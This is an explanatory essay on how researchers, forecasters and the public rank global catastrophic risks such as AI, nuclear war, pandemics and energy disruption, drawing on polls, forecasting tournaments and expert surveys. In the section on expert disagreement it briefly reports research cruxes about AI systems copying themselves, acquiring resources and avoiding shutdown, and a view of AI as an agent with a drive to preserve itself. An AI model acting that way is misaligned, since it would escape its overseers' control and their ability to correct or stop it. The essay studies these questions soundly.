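| Engineered pathogens | 0% | 100% |

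Each share is correct, but together they add up to 167% because a catastrophe that needed a war, an AI system and a pathogen counts in full under all three. Removing both war and AI would reduce the risk by 58%, to 0.5%, rather than by the 67% you would expect from their separate shares.

War's share also depends on whether it includes every catastrophe that happens during a war or only those that war causes. In the example, a quarter of catastrophes happen during a war (0.3 out of 1.2), but a third of those would have happened in peacetime too. Counting every wartime catastrophe as caused by war would raise its share from 17% to 25%.

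Economists can make the shares add up to 100% with a method called the Shapley value. They introduce the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much risk each one adds. In this example biology gets about 69%, AI 24% and war 7%. These shares are less useful for making decisions. Preventing the war would still reduce the risk by 17%, so a government that relied on the 7% would underestimate the benefit of preventing it.

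A ranking by cause can therefore mislead if readers treat the causes as separate shares of the total risk. Biosecurity shouldn't necessarily get most of the money just because biology comes first in the example. It might be cheaper to restrict what AI systems will help with, or to prevent the war, which would also save the people the war would have killed.

### The case for keeping the causes apart

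Kemp complains that studies of global risk tend to become a "checklist of different threats". He calls the search for separate technical solutions useful but short-termist. In 1950, nuclear weapons were the only well-known global risk. Diplomacy that began in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by about 80%, yet countries have since started new arms races over algorithms and drones. Kemp wants to deal with the causes of arms races, which he traces to human psychology and the conditions that let it shape the world.

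The same cut is also good evidence for working on one threat at a time. Negotiators got rid of tens of thousands of warheads without first ending rivalry between states, and fewer warheads mean less soot in the worst possible war. Countries similarly repaired much of the damage to the ozone layer by phasing out particular chemicals. If powerful AI is only a decade or two away, there may not be time to reform how states and companies compete before dealing with it.

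Responsibility for separate causes is easier to assign. A government can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, check whether they do, and fine those that don't. No ministry is responsible for inequality, trade and arms races together. Separate causes are also easier to forecast, because people can agree more easily on what counts as a nuclear catastrophe than on what counts as a general loss of resilience.

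Accounts with many causes can be hard to disprove. Levitt (2019), in *Neglected Role of Inequality*, notes that the historian Alexander Demandt listed 210 causes for the fall of Rome, and argues that scholars have neglected one of them. With so many to choose from, a writer can explain any collapse after the event. Kemp's publisher, Penguin, claims that inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and over-expansion brought down these powers "in every case", which goes further than Kemp does in the book's introduction. Finding inequality before every collapse proves little, because most large ancient states were very unequal, including the Byzantine Empire, which lasted more than 1,000 years.

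A better test is whether more unequal states fell sooner or coped worse with similar shocks. Jehn reports some evidence that they did. More egalitarian early societies tended to last longer, Chinese emperors who took less from their subjects reigned longer, and studies by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine found that societies with broader political participation adapted better to disasters. These are correlations, and in some cases the causation could run the other way, since an emperor who feels secure can risk taxing people less.

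Forecasters could combine the two approaches by estimating the chance of an engineered catastrophe separately for a world with a major war and a world without one. These estimates could replace the invented figures in the example above.

### What research on connected risks has measured

Systemic risk is the danger that one failure spreads through a whole system. A polycrisis is a set of crises that become entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on global catastrophes has grown considerably over the past two decades. But CSER's *Global systemic risk* notes that AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war are usually studied separately, and that research on systemic risk seldom considers the worst cases.

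In 2023 Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others analysed the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states, using statistical methods from medical survival studies. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first 200 years and then levelled off. This supports the idea that states become more fragile with age, but doesn't show whether inequality, environmental damage or something else is the cause. The analysis also counts every kind of ending, including takeovers that ordinary people may hardly have noticed.

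In 2015 Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed mathematically that a densely connected network of banks can absorb small losses better than a sparse one, but spreads losses above a certain size. World trade may behave similarly. Trade links helped importers replace much of the oil they lost in 2026, but the 2011 floods in Thailand closed factories on several continents because companies kept few spare parts. Nobody has established how large a shock would have to be before trade links did more harm than good.

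That number is hard to estimate from history. Around 1200 BCE, several closely linked states in the eastern Mediterranean broke down within a century, amid drought, famine, earthquakes, invasions and the loss of trade in metals. The fall of one city might have led to the fall of the next, or the same shocks might have struck many places at once. To tell which happened, archaeologists would need to know the order in which the cities fell, but estimates of when even the well-studied city of Megiddo was destroyed span about 50 years. Assyria survived, so the links between states did not bring all of them down.

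This research gives reasons to doubt forecasts that treat the threats as independent, but it can't yet show how wrong those forecasts are. None of it gives a probability that linked crises will end modern civilisation.

### Which countries could withstand a disaster

In August 2026 Jehn, Kemp and colleagues compared how well different places might cope with a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity. They grouped disasters by their effects rather than their causes, according to Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* The first group blocks sunlight, as a nuclear war or large volcanic eruption would. The second destroys infrastructure, as a solar storm or major cyberattack might. The third is disease, whether natural or human-caused. Three of the four threats fit this scheme fairly well, but AI is split between cyberattacks and disease, and loss of control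 over AI has no group of its own.

Australia came out best because it is remote, grows a lot of food in several climate zones, and has its own energy and industry. Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand came next. Iceland is also isolated, but it is so far north that a loss of sunlight would be especially dangerous. Japan is an island nation but relies heavily on trade. The United States did poorly for such a rich country, partly because it could be a target in a nuclear war and partly because of what its response to COVID-19 showed about its politics.

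Jehn and colleagues reviewed hundreds of existing studies and reports, which identified Australia as resilient more often than any other country, according to ScienceAlert's *No Place on Earth Is Safe if All Hell Breaks Loose*. Australia was also the only country that this literature directly identified as resilient to all three kinds of disaster. This method depends on which countries earlier researchers chose to examine, so a country nobody has studied can't score well. David Denkenberger, who has worked with Jehn but took no part in the study, told Live Science that it would be useful to estimate next how likely and how severe the different catastrophes are. Without those estimates, the comparison can't show whether it is better to be safe from nuclear winter or from a pandemic.

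Kemp told Hindustan Times that "there's no place to hide." Even Australia imports fuel, medicine and fertiliser, so a long breakdown in trade would endanger it too.

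## Why do people rank the same threats differently?

Most people who answer polls think nuclear war or climate change is more likely than AI to end humanity, but forecasters in the XPT put AI first. Some of the disagreement arises because rankings use different time horizons and units, but people also disagree when they answer the same question. The news, the options a pollster offers, politics and moral values affect their answers. In one study, experts and superforecasters gave estimates of the risk from AI that differed by a factor of more than 100, and weeks of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

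### How the public ranks the four threats

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American adults, respondents could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, ahead of climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

The order is very different when people rate dangers to their own country. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) is based on a November 2025 survey of 11,099 people in the G7 countries and in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, who rated up to 32 risks. The table shows where the relevant risks ranked in each group, with 1 as the most serious.

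| Risk | G7 countries | Brazil, China, India and South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robots or AI | 17th | 18th |
| Disruption of energy supply | 20th | 17th |
| Use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor | 23rd | 26th |
| A future pandemic | 24th | 14th |
| Use of biological weapons by an aggressor | 25th | 21st |

Both groups rated an energy disruption as more serious than a nuclear attack. This makes sense given how the index works. It adds up five scores out of ten: the overall risk to the country, how soon the danger might come, whether it will grow in the next year, how much damage it would do, and how unprepared the country is. The total is then doubled to give a figure out of 100. Suppose one danger scores 10 for damage and 3 on everything else, while another scores 5 throughout:

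- first danger: (10 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) × 2 = 44
- second danger: (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) × 2 = 50

The second danger ranks higher, even though the first would be far more destructive. Polling ended three months before the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, so energy might rank higher today.

Polls about extinction have given people less chance to name energy shortages. YouGov (2022) offered Britons ten causes, including an alien invasion and the death of all bees, but neither an energy shortage nor an engineered disease. Only 3% chose "other". These results don't show whether people dismiss the two missing dangers or would have chosen them if the poll had listed them.

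Two polls from 2026 suggest that many people now take both war and AI seriously. In one, YouGov found that 53% of Britons thought another world war likely within five to ten years, up 12 points since April 2025. In the other, a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

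Some of the voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, or think that politicians can do nothing about it. Others may not fully believe their own answer. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an international Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven said the end of the world was near. About 8% expected it that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have acted on that belief by visiting their families to say goodbye or taking out loans they would never have to repay.

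### What changes with the question

In *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with about 17% who had chosen it from YouGov's list in 2023.

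The effect of the list may be larger. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, whereas people typically picked about two from YouGov's list. The extra answers should have raised the share of people naming each threat. That share did rise for climate change, from 38% to 58%, but for AI it still fell by almost half. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until a pollster mentions it, or may worry about looking silly.

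The way researchers group answers can also change which threat comes first. When categories were counted separately, climate change led, with 58% of people mentioning it, while 42% mentioned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When Elsey and Moss combined those weapons with war in general, 75% had mentioned at least one of them, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems. Fuel shortages had no category of their own and would have come under "resource scarcity".

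Percentages are even less reliable than rankings. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found an American median of only 5% for extinction from any cause this century, which should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone. The two surveys questioned different people, but such a large contradiction suggests that many people have no settled number in mind.

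### What the news does to the order

People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can remember examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

YouGov's British polls allow a test of this idea for extinction. The 2023 figures are those that Elsey and Moss quote.

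| Likely cause of extinction | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | Little change | 29% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | Little change | 17% |

YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points after Russia invaded Ukraine, with no real change for any other cause. Britain's own defences had not changed, but the invasion reminded people that a nuclear power might fight a war in Europe. It was both a vivid event and relevant evidence.

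COVID-19 had almost no such effect, even though it disrupted nearly everyone's life. The share choosing a pandemic rose by only three points between 2016 and 2022, which YouGov notes is within the margin of error. Support for government planning against pandemics rose more, by 11 points to 84%. People seem to have learned that pandemics are common enough to prepare for, but that humanity survives them.

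Concern about AI rose after ChatGPT's release and a widely reported warning in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) mentions both, but the poll can't separate their effects.

Some fears also fade over time. In the G7 countries, a future pandemic fell from sixth in the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index* in 2021 to 24th in 2025, while AI climbed from 29th to 17th. By the 2024 edition, fear of both nuclear attack and energy disruption had fallen from its level early in the war in Ukraine. The *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) recorded another fall in fear of energy disruption in most countries. These changes are not evidence that Europe's power grids or the world's laboratories had become safer.

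### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people judge a danger by certain qualities as well as by the number of deaths. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described how people had rated 81 hazards and found that two qualities accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. "Dread" covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. "Unknown" covers dangers that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted governments to regulate it.

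Experts used the word "risk" differently from laypeople, and their ratings closely followed the number of people a hazard could be expected to kill in a year. In one study Slovic described, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

Dread may help explain why the public fears nuclear war, which was among the most dreaded hazards in Slovic's research. A lack of dread may also help explain why the public is not concerned about energy shortage as a cause of extinction. Most people have lived through a power cut or a rise in fuel prices, and they expect somebody to fix the problem.

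Unfamiliarity explains less of the difference. In polls about extinction, AI ranked behind asteroids in Britain even in 2023, although it should rank near the top if people feared whatever was newest and least understood. DNA technology was among the least familiar hazards in Slovic's research, but pollsters seldom list engineered disease as an option.

Dread also reflects a danger's power to kill many people at once, which is part of its severity, so it isn't simply a bias. An expert who counts only average yearly deaths would score nuclear war at zero for every year since 1945.

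### Party and age

Politics strongly affects how Britons rate climate change but has little effect on how they rate the other threats. In January 2022, 61% of Labour voters chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 30% of Conservatives. The figures were 47% and 44% for nuclear war, 30% in both groups for a pandemic, and 6% and 10% for AI. Labour voters therefore ranked climate change first, while Conservatives ranked nuclear war first.

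Lack of knowledge doesn't explain such splits well. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided about climate change. They argued that people use their skills to defend their own group's view. AI had not yet divided Britain's parties in this way by 2022, but it could.

Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to mention AI, even though the subject was not in the party's manifesto. The researchers warn against reading much into this. Reform voters seldom mentioned climate change, which left one of their three answers free for another threat.

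Answers also differed by age. In 2022, 38% of people aged 65 and over chose a pandemic, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 24, while 35% of the older group and 52% of the younger group chose climate change. The youngest group had only 162 people, so its figures could easily be out by seven or eight points, but the 20-point gap for pandemics is far wider than that. COVID-19 was much more dangerous to older people, so each group may have been thinking of the threat that would affect it most.

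### Belief that the end is near

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, studied how apocalyptic belief affects people's response to global risks. Their main survey covered 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime.

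The third of Americans who expected "the end of the world" did not necessarily expect extinction. Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use the phrase to mean the collapse of civilisation, and others to mean a change that leads to a utopia. In a 2022 YouGov poll, only 9% of Britons thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime.

The survey measured five parts of a person's belief: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of risk, including geopolitical risks such as nuclear war, societal risks such as pandemics, technological risks such as AI, and economic risks such as supply chain collapse.

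Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential* that people who thought the end was near saw the risk as more severe. They were also more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

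Puzzlingly, people who expected the end of the world to be a good thing tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme measures against it.

Each person read about only one kind of risk, so the study can't show whether religious belief changes which threat people rank highest. It better explains why some people are more alarmed than others about danger in general. Participants in the XPT who were more alarmed about one threat also tended to be more alarmed about the others.

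### How much extinction matters to people

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which threat deserves more attention. The XPT superforecasters' figures gave about 44 million expected deaths for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons, on the assumption that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people. Now suppose that someone considers extinction ten times as bad as the deaths it causes, because it also prevents future generations from existing:

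- AI: 0.38% × 80 billion + 1.75% × 800 million ≈ 318 million
- nuclear weapons: 0.074% × 80 billion + 3.93% × 800 million ≈ 91 million

AI's lead grows from a factor of about 1.2 to a factor of 3.5. So longtermists, who give great weight to future people, have a reason to focus on AI even if they don't think it is more likely than other threats to cause harm.

Most people don't seem to reason this way unless someone prompts them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most saw a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. More judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences.

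People still want governments to prevent extinction. Participants in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covered 2,147 people in the United States and China, thought prevention deserved far more money and effort than it gets. But they thought the chance of extinction would have to reach about 30%, six times their own estimate, before preventing it should become society's highest priority. A longtermist might make it the highest priority at a 1% chance.

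### Why AI experts remain so far apart

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in an adversarial collaboration to find out why they disagreed about the risk from AI. The 11 who were concerned were all specialists in subjects related to the risk, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

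For several weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, discussed it and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted cruxes that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

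Neither side moved much towards the other. The institute found little sign that they had failed to listen or misunderstood each other's arguments. Their disagreement came more from different expectations about the long run and different ideas about how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. However, the question also covered outcomes milder than extinction, so the answers don't show that the two groups nearly agree about extinction itself.

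Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them university researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The second group wanted developers to proceed more slowly.

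The two clusters did not disagree on everything. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently take a danger seriously and think that its loudest critics exaggerate it.

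Field suggests that some sceptics simply don't know the research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

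Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each person one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much. By that stage 87 people remained, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only about 10% of those he emailed had replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he took part in. Even so, the result agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's. If people disagreed mainly because they didn't know the other side's arguments, several weeks of discussion should have made a visible difference.

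The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist", which Field says people online use to dismiss each other, don't help explain the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%, rejects the label "doomer". In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he places himself among the "reasonable people", between deniers who say zero and prophets of doom who say 99%. He uses his number mainly to convey that extinction is a serious possibility, so it is a different kind of statement from a forecaster's carefully chosen 0.38%.

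### Do warnings about AI advertise it?

The best-known warning about AI is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement puts AI in the same class as the other two threats but doesn't rank the three. It gives no probability or date, so someone who thought nuclear war ten times as likely could have signed it. It also leaves out climate change, which the public ranks far above AI.

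Critics asked why companies would warn people about their own products. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and made it harder to regulate the harms AI was already causing. Hindustan Times describes a similar worry from 2026. Repeated warnings that AI could outwit humans and cripple infrastructure have convinced some people that it would give any country that built it an overwhelming advantage, so more frightening predictions strengthen the case for investing in it.

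The claim that these warnings are advertising explains the motives of some signatories much better than others. The heads of AI companies gain if investors and governments believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. But Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Companies that warn of extinction also invite regulation, which makes advertising a less likely motive, although strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more.

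The claim about the effects of AI warnings doesn't depend on motives, because even a sincere warning could persuade a government to race for the technology. The claim is hard to test, since investors were also responding to rapid improvements in AI and to growing sales. Neither the claim about motives nor the one about effects shows how dangerous AI is, because a company can profit from a true warning.

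### Do they distract from present harms?

This objection is easier to test. If attention is limited, talk of extinction should make people care less about discrimination, false information or lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they had read.

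Opinion polls show the same pattern. In late 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers carried many warnings about human survival. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs, and these figures had barely changed since an earlier survey. Fear of AI did not replace other fears either. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten percentage points, while the share who named pandemics fell by only one, even though nobody could choose more than three causes.

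These results are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of harm at once, but they don't settle whether warnings distract governments. Ministers have limited staff, parliaments have limited time and research funders have fixed budgets, so work on one problem may well leave fewer resources for another. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, raised this kind of concern when it urged the prime minister not to neglect "here and now" threats to jobs. To test whether warnings have this effect, researchers would have to track budgets and laws, not headlines and opinions.

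### Whether failed predictions do any good

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers met in Vienna for that date, at the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, to discuss what the programme called the "sense and nonsense" in such predictions.

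Von Foerster's formula, in which *t* is the year, was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Each time the number of years left halves, the population roughly doubles, so it grows without limit as the date approaches. The formula fitted the past well and gave about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2025 it gave 96 billion, nearly 12 times the true figure, because it did not allow for falling birth rates. The Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who says the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a universal law. The concern in the conference programme was the opposite, a coming peak in the world's population.

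Von Foerster probably didn't mean the date literally, since it was his 115th birthday. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and he proposed high taxes on families with more than two children.

Some speakers in Vienna argued that a warning can do good by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. Alarm about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to cut pollution, and predictions of mass death from COVID-19 encouraged the lockdowns that helped to prevent it. In these cases, scientists could describe both a credible danger and a practical way to avoid it. The 2023 statement on AI contains no such remedy, though many of its signatories have proposed some elsewhere.

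The claim that a warning prevented a disaster needs evidence, because it could excuse any failed prediction. For the ozone layer, researchers can measure the banned chemicals and show that their decline allowed it to recover. But nobody has shown that von Foerster's article helped lower birth rates, which fell for many reasons, including better education and contraception.

False alarms can also do harm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify a campaign in which India's government sterilised more than 6 million men in one year in the 1970s, many of them under pressure. A wrong warning about AI or synthetic biology might lead governments to block useful medicines, or to watch people's computers and laboratories more closely than the danger justifies.

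Another worry is that frightened people give up. Grist reported on Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability whose 2018 paper predicted that climate change would soon cause society to collapse. By his count, people downloaded it more than a million times. Some readers left their jobs to join the protest group Extinction Rebellion, while critics accused him of overstating the science and spreading defeatism.

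In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet agrees with the critics that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change. His own survey gives that claim little support, because people who thought the end was near wanted more drastic action. But he surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether a new warning would move them to act or to despair.
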